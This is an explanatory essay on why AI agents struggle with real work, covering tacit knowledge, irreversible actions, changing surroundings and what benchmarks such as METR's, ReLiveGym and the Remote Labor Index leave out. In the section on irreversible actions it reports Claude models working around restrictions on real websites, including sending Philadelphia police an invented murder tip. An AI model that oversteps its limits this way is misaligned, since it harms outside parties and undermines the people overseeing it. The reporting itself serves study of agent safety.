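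Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, is in the body. Collins thinks that science can in principle spell this out too, and that only the way our bodies and brains happen to work stops us from using the resulting instructions. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may differ from the ideal depends on what the baker's society accepts. Collins thinks that, "as far as we can foresee", nobody will make this kind of knowledge explicit.

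At the furniture maker, the three kinds might look like this:

| Kind | Example | How a machine might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | The box supplier's representative gives way near the end of a quarter | Somebody mentions it |
| Somatic | A packer can feel that a box is too soft | Sensors, and records of which boxes failed |
| Collective | How hard the company can press an old supplier before it seems rude | Long exposure to how people there behave |

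Language models have made the last row look less difficult to automate. They handle many social conventions that nobody listed for them, because people write constantly about what is rude, funny or unfair. But the text the models learn from is about whole societies, and almost nobody writes about a 40-person firm's own conventions.

### Learning from examples instead of rules

Machine learning weakened Polanyi's paradox by removing the need to state the rules. Suppose the furniture maker photographs 10,000 boxes and notes which ones later collapsed. A program starts with arbitrary settings and predicts whether each box collapsed. After each prediction, it adjusts its settings slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. Eventually it may predict collapses well without anyone specifying what a weak box looks like. In 2014, Autor saw machine learning as a possible way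 around the paradox but found its results at the time patchy.

The best evidence that the method can capture workplace skill comes from a study by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed 5,172 people who answered customers' technical questions by chat for a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the economists could compare workers who had it with workers who didn't yet. The assistant suggested replies, which workers could use or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats, with information about which ones the company's best workers had handled.

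Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled and newest workers improved by about 30%, while the best got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. The weaker workers' messages also came to resemble those of the stronger ones. During an outage, workers who had used the assistant kept part of their improvement, so they had probably learned something from it.

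The company already had a written record of a huge number of conversations and how each one had ended, so nobody had to ask the best workers what they were doing. The number of conversations mattered because the assistant needed enough examples of a problem to help with it. It helped most with moderately rare problems, since workers already knew how to handle the common ones and it had too few examples of the rarest.

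The furniture maker's dealings with its box supplier are rarer still. If they renegotiate once a year, ten years of records contain only ten examples, and those leave out the phone calls. Even a complete archive of every other company's negotiations wouldn't include the fact that this supplier once rushed an order through without charging extra.

### A five-minute job for an insider

METR used its own code to measure how much this kind of local knowledge matters. Kwa and colleagues define "context" as information that experienced employees use but that the task description omits and most outside experts don't know. For example, a maintainer fixing a bug may guess its cause from earlier bugs in the same program, and may know whether the organization wants a quick patch or a thorough repair.

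They took five real issues from an internal code project and split one of them in two, which made six jobs. The project's maintainers had already done all six. Skilled outside contractors then attempted four of them, and three models from 2024 attempted all six. Maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work, from 0 for a solution that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for one they could accept unchanged. For the four jobs that contractors attempted, the times and o1's grades were:

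| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time | Average grade of OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing file | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 0.88 |
| One half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 0.85 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0 |
| Change the weighting in a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0 |

The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. The gap on the weighting job was larger than measured, because the contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it. The comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet none of the three models completed that job in about 30 attempts.

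The contractors' times were clearly a better predictor of o1's performance on these four jobs than the maintainers' times. The simplified formula $h/(h+t)$, where $h$ is o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and $t$ is the length of the job, gives an average success rate of 83% with the maintainers' times and 31% with the contractors'. o1's actual average grade was 0.43, though a grade isn't quite a success rate. METR therefore advises people to read a two-hour task in its collection as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for somebody who knows the project.

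The contractors needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainers, whether the job took 5 minutes or 20. That looks more like a fixed start-up time than general slowness, though METR doesn't discuss it. A second check by Kwa and colleagues fits this pattern. On four public coding tasks that annotators had rated as fixes of under 15 minutes, outsiders took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two tasks rated at one to four hours, they took two to three hours, much as the annotators expected. If the pattern holds, missing context hurts most on small jobs, which is an odd place for an AI to be weak. But the evidence is a handful of attempts, and no contractor tried the longest internal job, which took a maintainer almost four hours.

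Contractors had to ask what a particular data tool was, or remind themselves how a statistical method worked. The models didn't need the tools explained, but they struggled with the wider project around the code they were changing.

Maintainers also checked work faster, taking about 3.5 minutes to grade an attempt compared with 8 for contractors, and they agreed with each other far more often. Delegation saves time only when checking takes less than $pT$, so even with a maintainer checking, an agent would have to succeed on more than 70% of five-minute jobs to be worth using.

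### Asking the experts

The simplest way to get knowledge that is only in somebody's head is to ask, but experts can leave out much of what they know. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), medical researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, and compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps. The experts left out 71% of the steps that involved clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action, rather than just naming it, only 13% of the time.

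Experts unintentionally leave steps out when they describe their work, because after years of practice they perform many steps automatically and no longer notice them. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for recovering these steps. The interviewer takes the expert through the job in order and asks at each point what they look for, what they choose between, and what goes wrong for beginners.

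Gary Klein used a version of this method with fire commanders, going over a single difficult incident several times. One lieutenant had ordered a crew out of a burning house moments before the floor collapsed, and attributed the decision to a sixth sense. Klein's questions revealed the cues behind it. The room was hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, the fire was strangely quiet, and it didn't react to water. The main fire was in the basement, below the crew.

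Interviews recover much of this knowledge, but not all of it. The same three cricothyrotomy experts described 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% after prompting. The true omission rate may be higher, because the researchers built their list of steps from interviews with three other surgeons. Any step that all the surgeons had stopped noticing would be missing from the list.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, found a similar gap among ten trauma surgeons who described how to insert a temporary tube into a damaged leg artery. Unaided surgeons left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. An interview using cognitive task analysis produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate, but only one surgeon had that interview, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The two studies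 agree more firmly that unaided descriptions leave out decisions more than anything else. A machine following a manual based on such descriptions would lack instructions for when to depart from the usual steps.

The method is also slow. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends interviews, typically with more than 15 experts, which take about three to six months in all. This makes sense for an operation that thousands of surgeons perform in much the same way. A company is unlikely to do it for one box supplier, whose representative might change jobs before the interviews end.

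### Does a model have to learn on the job?

Employees pick up local knowledge mostly by staying in the job. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI models' inability to learn this way was a major obstacle to their replacing office workers. A model may do a task fairly well on its first day, but six months of corrections won't make it any better at the task.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away at the first mistake, and writing notes for the next student. No beginner could play well just from reading the notes, however good they were.

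The argument depends on the difference between a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and its context, the text available to it during a task. Using a model does not normally change its weights, so information from one session is lost unless it is saved, usually as notes that the model reads in the next.

Others think that better reading and better notes will be enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in February 2026 that learning on the job might turn out not to be a barrier, because general training and long contexts could provide most of what a model needs. A context of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Few new employees read that much about their company in their first month.

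A machine also loses less time by forgetting than a person does. Suppose that getting to know a project takes a person 75 minutes, about what METR's contractors needed. An employee who does 100 five-minute jobs learns the project once and spends 575 minutes in total. A contractor who forgot everything after each job would spend 8,000. An agent that can reread the whole project in a minute or two loses little time by forgetting it. Rereading can therefore replace remembering for knowledge that is in the files, but not for what the agent learned by asking somebody or by making a mistake that a customer noticed, unless the agent wrote a good note about it.

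Kwa and colleagues suggested in 2025 that long tasks might solve the problem without any new method. New hires usually begin to be useful after about a month, so an agent that could handle a month-long task might pick up the context as they do, during the task. The time horizon is about a week and doubles every 3.6 months, so at that rate it will reach a month in about seven months. However, METR builds its tasks to need very little context, so a month-long time horizon wouldn't show that an agent can learn how a particular company works.

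The available measurements point in different directions:

- CL-bench, which researchers at Tencent and Fudan University released in early 2026, gives models long documents containing new rules or facts, and tasks that they can solve only by learning from those documents. Ten leading models solved 17% of the tasks on average, and the best solved 24%. Those models are now several generations old.
- In $\tau^\tau$-Bench, having a company's records wasn't enough, because the agents searched them by keyword instead of reading them.
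- EdgeBench is more hopeful, since agents there did better when they kept their experience than when they started again.
- In an experiment in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 jobs on projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with it. One reason METR considered was that the developers knew things about their projects that the AI didn't. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, returning developers were about 18% faster with AI, although the margin of error included no effect.

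The last result is mildly encouraging for Amodei's side. Nobody had taught the newer models about those projects, yet the developers' advantage in knowledge seems to have mattered less. But software projects are unusually well documented because the code itself records most past decisions, and a purchasing department has no comparable record.

Further training can put local knowledge into a model's weights, but it can damage what the model already knows. A developer also can't put one company's secrets into a model that the company's competitors use, so each customer would need a separate version.

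### What people only say aloud

Neither side's solution helps with knowledge that never reaches the model in any form. Collins and Thorne argue that science depends on this knowledge, particularly near the frontier, where experts talk long before they publish. In one of their examples, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One physicist called it professionally done, but the group decided not to pursue it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's contributors mostly cited each other, and the paper resembled older attacks on relativity. Physicists learn to make such judgments largely through conversation in small groups, and a language model isn't part of those groups.

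A model with a search tool could check several of these things, including the author's record and who cites whom, though Collins and Thorne point out that it is hard to say how much self-citation is too much. They claim more broadly that models improve mainly because people write more down, and that models don't contribute original thought. The Navier–Stokes proof refutes that, since nobody had written it down for the agents to find. Their narrower point about timing still holds, because a model that had read everything in print about the new laser would also have put the capacitor on the bench.

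Companies could record more of their conversations, and models can now follow speech. (The section on changing the task covers how to make such records useful to a machine.) Collins and Thorne doubt that listening alone would be enough. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and still couldn't make all of their judgments, which he and Thorne attribute to his lack of general training in physics. They also worry about what else a model would hear, because expert groups control who takes part in their discussions, while an open stream of talk is unfiltered.

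Some people who have this knowledge may not want to share it. Chats from the software company's best support workers helped train a tool that brought their colleagues closer to their level, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond asked whether such workers should be paid for that contribution. A buyer who is the only person able to handle the box supplier has a reason to leave things out of the notes, because complete notes would make the buyer easier to replace.

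## Actions that cannot be undone in a world that keeps changing

An agent whose notes don't explain how to handle the box supplier could learn by trial and error if mistakes were harmless, but it can't take back a threatening email sent to a real supplier.

Three features of real work get in the way of trial and error. People often lump them together, but they call for different remedies:

| Feature | With the box supplier | What would help |
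|---|---|---|
| Irreversible mistakes | A threat offends the representative | A way to take the email back |
| Resources that run out | The factory has boxes for only three more weeks | More boxes |
| Surroundings that change | Cardboard prices rise while the agent compares quotes | Noticing the rise, or acting sooner |

Irreversible actions and changing surroundings need different remedies. More boxes wouldn't undo the threat, and recalling the email wouldn't bring back last week's cardboard price. The remedies can even conflict, because an agent should hesitate when it might make an irreversible mistake, but it can lose by hesitating when its surroundings are changing.

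### What a second try is worth

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of getting a task right on each try. If it can start over and has a cheap way to check the result, its chance of succeeding within $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.3$, an agent succeeds 30% of the time with one try, 66% with three and 97% with ten. Most of the benefit of retrying comes early, since the second try adds 21 percentage points, the third 15 and the tenth only about one.

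Every step in a long job is another chance to make a fatal error. If each of 100 steps carries a 1% chance of one, only 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰) will succeed. For 90% to succeed, the agent would need a fatal error rate of about one in a thousand per step.

The same 1% error rate does far less harm when the agent can recover:

| After an error, the agent can... | Result over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| do nothing about it | 37% of runs succeed |
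| start the job again, but it notices errors only at the end | it succeeds after about 273 steps on average |
| start the job again as soon as the error happens | it succeeds after about 173 steps |
| redo only the step that failed | it succeeds after about 101 steps |

Real jobs usually combine the cases in the first and last rows. If the agent can redo 99 of the steps and one is irreversible, 99% of runs succeed. The number of irreversible steps therefore matters much more than the length of the job.

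All of this assumes that tries and steps are independent, so that one failure doesn't change the odds of the next. Real errors repeat, as they did in METR's repeated runs, because each new try uses the same model, with the same instructions and weaknesses. Suppose the 30% average comes from two equally common kinds of task, one on which the agent succeeds 60% of the time and one on which it never does. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is then 50%, instead of the 97% that independence would give.

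When a single error ruins a job, more jobs survive if the errors are concentrated in a few of them. Suppose each job takes 100 steps and the agent errs on 1% of steps on average. If every step carries the same independent risk, about 37% of jobs survive. If the agent instead errs on 10% of steps in one job out of ten and never errs in the other nine, about 90% survive. Retrying helps less when an agent keeps failing on the same kinds of jobs, but people can learn which jobs not to give it.

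### Training without restarts

Reinforcement learning can work despite irreversible moves within an attempt because it can restart millions of times. The Go program KataGo can't take back a move, but it can start another game and learn to avoid that move. But training stalls when nothing returns the world to its starting state between attempts.

A developer can train the agent in a simulator, which can be restarted as often as necessary, but the agent will also learn the simulator's errors, such as that suppliers forget being lied to. Recorded data are easy to reuse, but they can't show how a supplier would have answered a threat that nobody made. The remaining option is to let the agent practice in the real world, but only on actions with small or repairable consequences. Training on recorded data or low-stakes actions gives the agent the least practice at the decisions where mistakes do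 the most harm.

A robot that practices in a real room makes a mess, and if a person has to put every dropped object back, that person's time limits how much the robot can learn. In 2018, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues proposed *Leave No Trace*, in which a robot learns two behaviors together, one that does the task and one that returns everything to its starting state. The robot also estimates how likely the second behavior is to succeed, so it can stop before taking an action it couldn't reverse.

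*Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) reviews the methods that followed. One approach links tasks so that the end of one is the start of another, as when a robot puts a cup on a shelf and then practices taking it down. In another, a second robot acts as teacher, restoring the scene and keeping the learner safe. In the paper's own method, AI models that interpret images run the practice.

In *ENPIRE* (2026), an AI agent restores the workspace after each attempt by calling a series of ready-made movement skills. For delicate jobs, it sets the robot up just before the hardest moment, such as inserting a pin or seating a graphics card in its slot. This can be more useful than returning to the start, because the robot spends its practice on the part it is most likely to get wrong.

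*CRONOS* (2026) tested robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, and found that they learned less from the same amount of practice when the scene was reset less often. It then tested returning only the robot's arm to its usual position between tasks, which needs no human help, and leaving the objects where they lay. This raised one model's success rate by 25 percentage points when full resets came every 320 steps and by 10 points when they came every 2,560.

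*CRONOS* attributes this to the demonstrations the models first learned from, which usually begin with the arm in one fixed position, so the models perform worse from an unusual one. Part of the apparent harm from going without resets therefore came from an unfamiliar pose. The gain may be smaller at the longer interval because disorder among the objects builds up and matters more with time, though two figures can't establish that. Another benchmark, *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), varies how reversible a task is in order to measure what its title calls the "reset-free RL cliff" (RL is reinforcement learning).

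These methods work because a robot can put a pin back in its tray. If it snaps the pin, the laboratory needs a new one, and the problem becomes one of limited resources. Some office actions can also be undone. An agent could learn to cancel an order before it ships, or to restore a file it has deleted. But it could not learn to make the supplier's representative forget a threat.

### Weeks of recorded news

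In most evaluations, nothing happens unless the agent makes it happen. If $s_k$ is the state of the task after $k$ actions and $a_k$ is the agent's next action, then

$$s_{k+1} = g(s_k, a_k)$$

where $g$ stands for the rules of the environment. The agent can think for an hour, and the files will be as it left them.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) built the opposite kind of test, *ReLiveGym*, in October. It replays recorded news articles, market prices, company filings, prediction markets and Reddit posts to agents over simulated weeks. A simulated clock hides everything that hasn't happened yet and advances only when the agent chooses to wait. The agent's actions don't change the recorded events. All the data come from after 1 March 2026, later than the tested models' training data.

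Timing affects the score differently across the eight tasks. One requires a news digest once a day. In another, the agent has to warn of important news before a prediction market's price moves, and it gets no credit for a later warning. In a third, the agent is penalized for declaring a dispute settled too early.

Jin and colleagues gave agents three ways to decide when to act. An agent could choose how long to sleep, write a small program that watched for events and woke it, or schedule jobs to wake it at set times. On two browser tasks, agents that chose how long to sleep sometimes skipped whole days, while scheduled jobs worked much better. On a forecasting task, the ranking was reversed. Agents with scheduled jobs woke most often, and each time they pushed their forecasts closer to a firm yes or no, which left them overconfident and often wrong.

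Some of the failures would be hard to spot in a short test:

- One agent running Claude Haiku produced its daily digest correctly for a week, slept for three weeks, and tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day.
- On a task about predicting popular Reddit posts, agents usually picked a sleep interval at the start and kept it. A run that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, against 38 for runs that woke every six.
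- One agent running Qwen3.7-plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, woke on schedule and did nothing every time.

Mistakes of this kind made the results unreliable. On every task, the largest source of variation was the difference between repeated runs of the same model with the same set-up. On the routine tasks, though, the best set-ups completed work on time, and Qwen3.7-plus had perfect on-time accuracy in some of them. Fairly cheap models can therefore attend to a task steadily for several weeks, but doing well in the first week doesn't guarantee doing well in the fourth. The test left out the strongest models because they cost too much to run for simulated weeks, so it doesn't measure how often they make such mistakes.

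*ReLiveGym* also gave every agent a fixed budget for its own computing and a daily summary of what remained, and the agent had to stop when the money was gone. Many ran out despite the summaries. In the worst combination for Qwen3.7-plus, the budget lasted for an average of 17% of the period. Cost and score were almost unrelated across the set-ups. An agent that checks the news every few minutes spends money through many quiet hours and may have none left when something happens.

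One remedy was to start three copies of an agent, count only the answers of whichever copy had done best so far, and stop the weaker ones on the second and seventh days. On the Reddit task, this raised scores in every set-up and cost about 1.6 times as much. It works as a kind of retry when events can't be reversed, because the copies make their attempts at the same time instead of one after another. But it didn't consistently help with the warnings about news, where a bad choice at the start wasn't the main problem.

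Three copies of a buyer can't all negotiate with the same supplier, which points to the main limit of the test. In the real world, the next state depends on the agent as well as on the passage of time:

$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, t)$$

In a recording, the agent's action $a_t$ has no effect on what happens next. If an agent bought heavily in a replayed market, the price would still move as it did in the recording. This does little harm when the job is to watch and report, but it means a recording can't test negotiation. The simulated clock also doesn't count the time an agent spends thinking, so the test can't show whether the agent would be too slow.

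### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimated how much irreversible work people give to agents. The company had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or sending a message, by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way.

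The 0.8% is small partly because it is a share of individual actions, and a coding agent may make hundreds of reversible file edits in one job. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of jobs with 100 actions would contain at least one irreversible action. Irreversible actions surely cluster in certain jobs, so the true share is lower, but it could still be many times 0.8%.

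The figure also reflects what people choose to delegate. Software made up nearly half of the tool calls, and programmers can test code and restore earlier versions. A low rate of irreversible actions may just mean that people keep the irreversible work for themselves. The classification is also uncertain because Claude had to judge each action from its immediate context, sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, and couldn't always tell a real financial trade from a simulated one.

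A rate also doesn't measure how severe the rare cases are. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, including sites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic found "minimal real-world impact" in the cases it had identified. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), in most cases Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

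The case that drew most attention happened on 18 July, when Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to think up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out, and one of the pages was a police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. The police learned of it on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

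The spam filter, rather than anything the agent or its developers had planned, prevented the harm. With an ordinary-looking tip and a less careful system, detectives might have spent hours on a false lead in a case that, as the police pointed out, involved grieving families. An 81-day gap also leaves little chance of correcting a mistake before it has an effect, because somebody has to notice it in time.

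Anthropic had tried to rule out harmful actions in advance. Its instructions barred Claude from buying anything, signing up for or logging into accounts, typing in personal data, and sending anything that could do damage, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A person would probably have known not to submit a false murder tip, even without being told. The unclear goal made the mistake more likely, and the mistake was worse because it could not be undone.

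The incident also shows that a developer can confuse resetting a test with undoing its effects. Anthropic could restart its evaluation at any time with a fresh copy of the model and an empty record, but the police site kept the tip, which was real to everyone outside the test.

### What the defenses cost

The usual defenses try to make irreversible steps reversible, or have a person review those that remain before they are carried out. All of these defenses take time, but there is little published evidence on how much, so the figures below are invented to illustrate where the time is spent.

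A staging copy is a duplicate of a system, such as the furniture maker's online shop, where an agent can work before anyone applies its changes to the real one. Mistakes there harm nobody, and the agent can restart as often as needed. But somebody has to build the copy and keep it up to date. If the agent spends a week reorganizing it while 200 orders arrive at the real shop, somebody has to reconcile the two. The copy also contains no real customers or suppliers, so a staging copy of a negotiation is only a simulation. Anthropic's tests show what can happen when an agent practices on the real thing.

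An undo feature lets an action go ahead but leaves time to reverse it. An email program can hold each message for an hour before sending it, and a database can keep deleted records for a month. Holding ten emails for an hour each adds ten hours to a negotiation, which hardly matters when the supplier takes a day to answer each one. But an hour's delay could make a warning about a price change useless if the price moves before the warning arrives. Some actions can be only partly undone. A shop can refund a customer it overcharged, but the customer may still shop elsewhere next time.

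The time needed for a person to approve an agent's actions depends almost entirely on how many actions need approval. Suppose a job takes 125 actions of ten seconds each, or about 21 minutes. If a person needs five minutes to notice each request and half a minute to decide, approving every action adds more than 11 hours and takes an hour of the person's attention. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8%, one of the 125 actions would be irreversible, and approving only that one would add five and a half minutes.

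It is hard to know which actions are dangerous. Either somebody has to list them in advance, which failed in Philadelphia, or the agent has to recognize them itself. Having a person approve every action avoids that problem, but people seem not to keep it up. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users have to approve each action unless they change the settings. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users.

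Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary, and argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That seems right for code, where a user who steps in a minute late can restore the previous version, but it is less convincing for emails, payments and police forms, where stepping in a minute late achieves nothing. People also seem less involved when agents do harder work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, partly because approval becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

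Each of these defenses gives the surroundings more time to change. For example, if the box supplier's offer ends at noon on Friday and the manager doesn't get to the agent's request for approval until Monday, the furniture maker avoids a careless reply but loses the offer.

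## What current evaluations test and what they leave out

The furniture maker can lose a supplier's offer because the manager takes until Monday to approve a reply, but most tests of AI agents don't allow for this. Time in the test stops while the agent waits, there is no manager, and the supplier would make the same offer in the next run. Test designers know that real work is different, but it is hard to build a usable test any other way.

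### Why tests come out tidy

A useful benchmark task has to meet four requirements. Somebody must be able to grade the result. Designers must be able to run the task again from the same starting point, both to average out luck and to compare new models with old ones. A competent person must be able to solve it from the instructions and files, since otherwise a failure may only mean that the agent lacked a fact nobody gave it. And a failed attempt must not hurt anyone. Each requirement tends to push out some of the mess:

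| Requirement | What designers usually do | What this tends to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Gradable | Choose work that a judge can check soon after the agent finishes | Unclear goals, slow or noisy feedback |
| Repeatable | Start every run from the same copy and keep live people out | Reacting counterparties, changing surroundings |
| Solvable from its instructions | Add the missing facts and files | Tacit knowledge, gaps in the goal |
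| Safe to fail | Run the agent in a closed-off copy of the real system | Actions that cannot be undone, real counterparties |

Suppose someone turned the box negotiation into a benchmark task. To make it gradable, they define "a better deal" as a lower price per box. To make it repeatable, they have an AI model play the sales representative and wipe its memory after each run. They mention in the brief that this supplier once rushed an order, so that the agent has a fair chance, and they prevent emails from leaving the computer for safety. Each decision is sensible, but the agent now has an unambiguous goal, a supplier who won't remember being treated badly in an earlier run, and a fact that only the buyer would otherwise know.

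Gradable tasks also make good training material, so a benchmark that doesn't overstate AI ability at all needs more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies use for training. METR considers such tasks hard to build. The choice of tasks may also make progress look faster than it is. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, and it thinks other benchmark developers do the same.

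In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR expects every benchmark to be easier than the real work it imitates, but leaves open whether the gap is constant or growing. Which of these is true matters a lot for forecasts. Suppose the time horizon on benchmark tasks doubles every four months. If the horizon on real work is always an eighth as long, it lags by three doublings, or one year, and the benchmark is still a good guide to the pace of progress. But if both horizons start at one hour and the real one doubles only every eight months, then after two years the benchmark horizon is 64 hours and the real one is 8, and the gap keeps widening.

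### Which components the tests contain

The table below covers seven evaluations. Three of them are new here:

- APEX-Agents, from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers, gives agents jobs from banking, consulting and law, along with a set of project files.
- Gaia2, from researchers at Meta, puts agents in a simulated phone, with email, messages and a calendar, where events happen while the agent works.
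- For *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 errands and office tasks, such as rebooking a trip or matching invoices to orders.

Time Horizon 1.1 is the enlarged task set that METR introduced in 2026. "Present" means that agents encounter the component in roughly the form it takes at work. "Simulated" means that a program, a planted complication or another AI model stands in for it. The marks are judgments about how each test works, and the tests' designers might dispute some of them.

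| Evaluation | Unclear goals | Poor feedback | Reacting counterparties | Tacit knowledge | Actions that cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Mostly absent: METR aims for well-specified tasks | Present: on some tasks agents can't check their own score | Mostly absent: no task involves a conversation with a person | Absent: the tasks are self-contained | Simulated: some tasks ration guesses, but each run starts afresh |
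| GDPval | Mostly absent: most tasks are well specified | Present: nobody reacts until the work is finished | Absent: one request, one delivery | Absent: the files come with the task | Absent: nobody acts on the result |
| Remote Labor Index | Present in part: judges expect standards that the brief doesn't list | Present in part: no client comments on a draft | Absent: no contact with clients | Absent: the brief and files are complete | Absent: the agent only delivers files |
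| APEX-Agents | Mostly absent: a list of criteria defines a good answer | Present: the agent can't see the criteria | Absent: colleagues appear only in stored files | Absent: the facts are in the files | Absent: the agent works on a copy |
| Gaia2 | Simulated: some requests are deliberately ambiguous or impossible | Simulated: some runs include failing tools | Simulated: other AI agents run some of the apps | Absent: the facts are in the phone | Simulated: time passes while the agent thinks |
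| Vending-Bench | Absent: the score is the bank balance | Simulated: sales vary with season and weather | Simulated: suppliers haggle and mislead | Absent: the shop has no past to know about | Simulated: lost money stays lost until the next run |
| AGIBenchmark | Absent: the rules are explicit, and a notice announces any change | Simulated: some replies don't reveal whether an action worked | Absent: nobody opposes the agent | Absent: the rules and data come with the task | Simulated: a forbidden action counts even if the agent repairs it |

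None of the seven evaluations includes tacit knowledge, because it is hard to build into a test. If a task depends on something nobody wrote down, the designer must either write it down, so that it is no longer tacit, or accept that agents will fail for lack of information. The closest workaround is to give the fact to a simulated colleague who shares it when asked, as the tests of unclear goals did. This measures whether agents ask, but somebody still has to know the fact and write it into the simulation.

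Missing feedback is the easiest component to include, because designers only have to withhold the score. Slow and noisy feedback are much rarer, since a test with real delays would take as long as the work. Counterparties are only simulated, and those in Gaia2 do not try to gain an advantage over the agent.

Agents' Last Exam, another difficult test of agents that operate computers, has no row because its results divide the tasks by difficulty and not by what makes them difficult. According to Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier*, Claude Fable 5, which has since had two successors, passed none of the tasks in the top tier, even though it ranked first on Agent Arena, a leaderboard of long tasks that require tools such as web search. The result doesn't show whether mess, length, poor vision or plain difficulty caused the failures.

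A model's score can also change for reasons unrelated to its skill. When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity filter, the model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a coding benchmark from Mercor, about ten points lower than when it debuted in June. The filter had flagged harmless coding requests and sent them to an older model. Results on Mercor's professional-services tasks hardly changed.

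### How the Remote Labor Index chose its projects

The *Remote Labor Index* comes closest of these tests to measuring paid work. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and dropped those that didn't suit a standardized test. They hired 358 experienced freelancers from the remaining categories, who sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 each. They also collected some projects from outside Upwork. After several rounds of review, 240 projects from 23 categories remained. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours, and the median cost was $200. Typical examples are a 3D animation of a pair of earbuds, a floor plan drawn from an old scan, and a browser game.

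Mazeika and colleagues left out:

- work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring;
- work that requires a team, such as project management;
- work on a client's live systems, such as testing its website;
- work that takes time to judge, such as improving a site's position in search results;
- open-ended contracts and physical work, such as local photography.

They then cleaned the remaining projects until the brief and files contained everything necessary, asking the freelancers for anything missing. They kept the client's original wording where possible, but the briefs came from people who had already finished the job and knew what the client had accepted. The agents' instructions included the sentence "Do not ask any questions."

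Each of these steps applies one of the four requirements. Together, the steps removed almost all counterparties, tacit knowledge, slow feedback and irreversible actions.

The evaluation by Mazeika and colleagues kept some of the unclear goals of real work. An agent that drew a logo, for example, had to meet standards of taste that the brief didn't list. The researchers first tried grading each project against a checklist, but an agent could satisfy every item and still produce work below a professional standard, especially in design. They therefore had people compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Two or three people judged each result, taking about 11 minutes each, and they agreed 94% of the time.

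The evaluation also kept some of the difficulty of working without feedback. Many early failures happened because agents couldn't check their own work, particularly when that meant viewing a building from several angles or playing a game. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes. Nearly 18% of deliverables had corrupt or unusable files, and about 36% were incomplete.

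### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The index's main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which judges find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best score has risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

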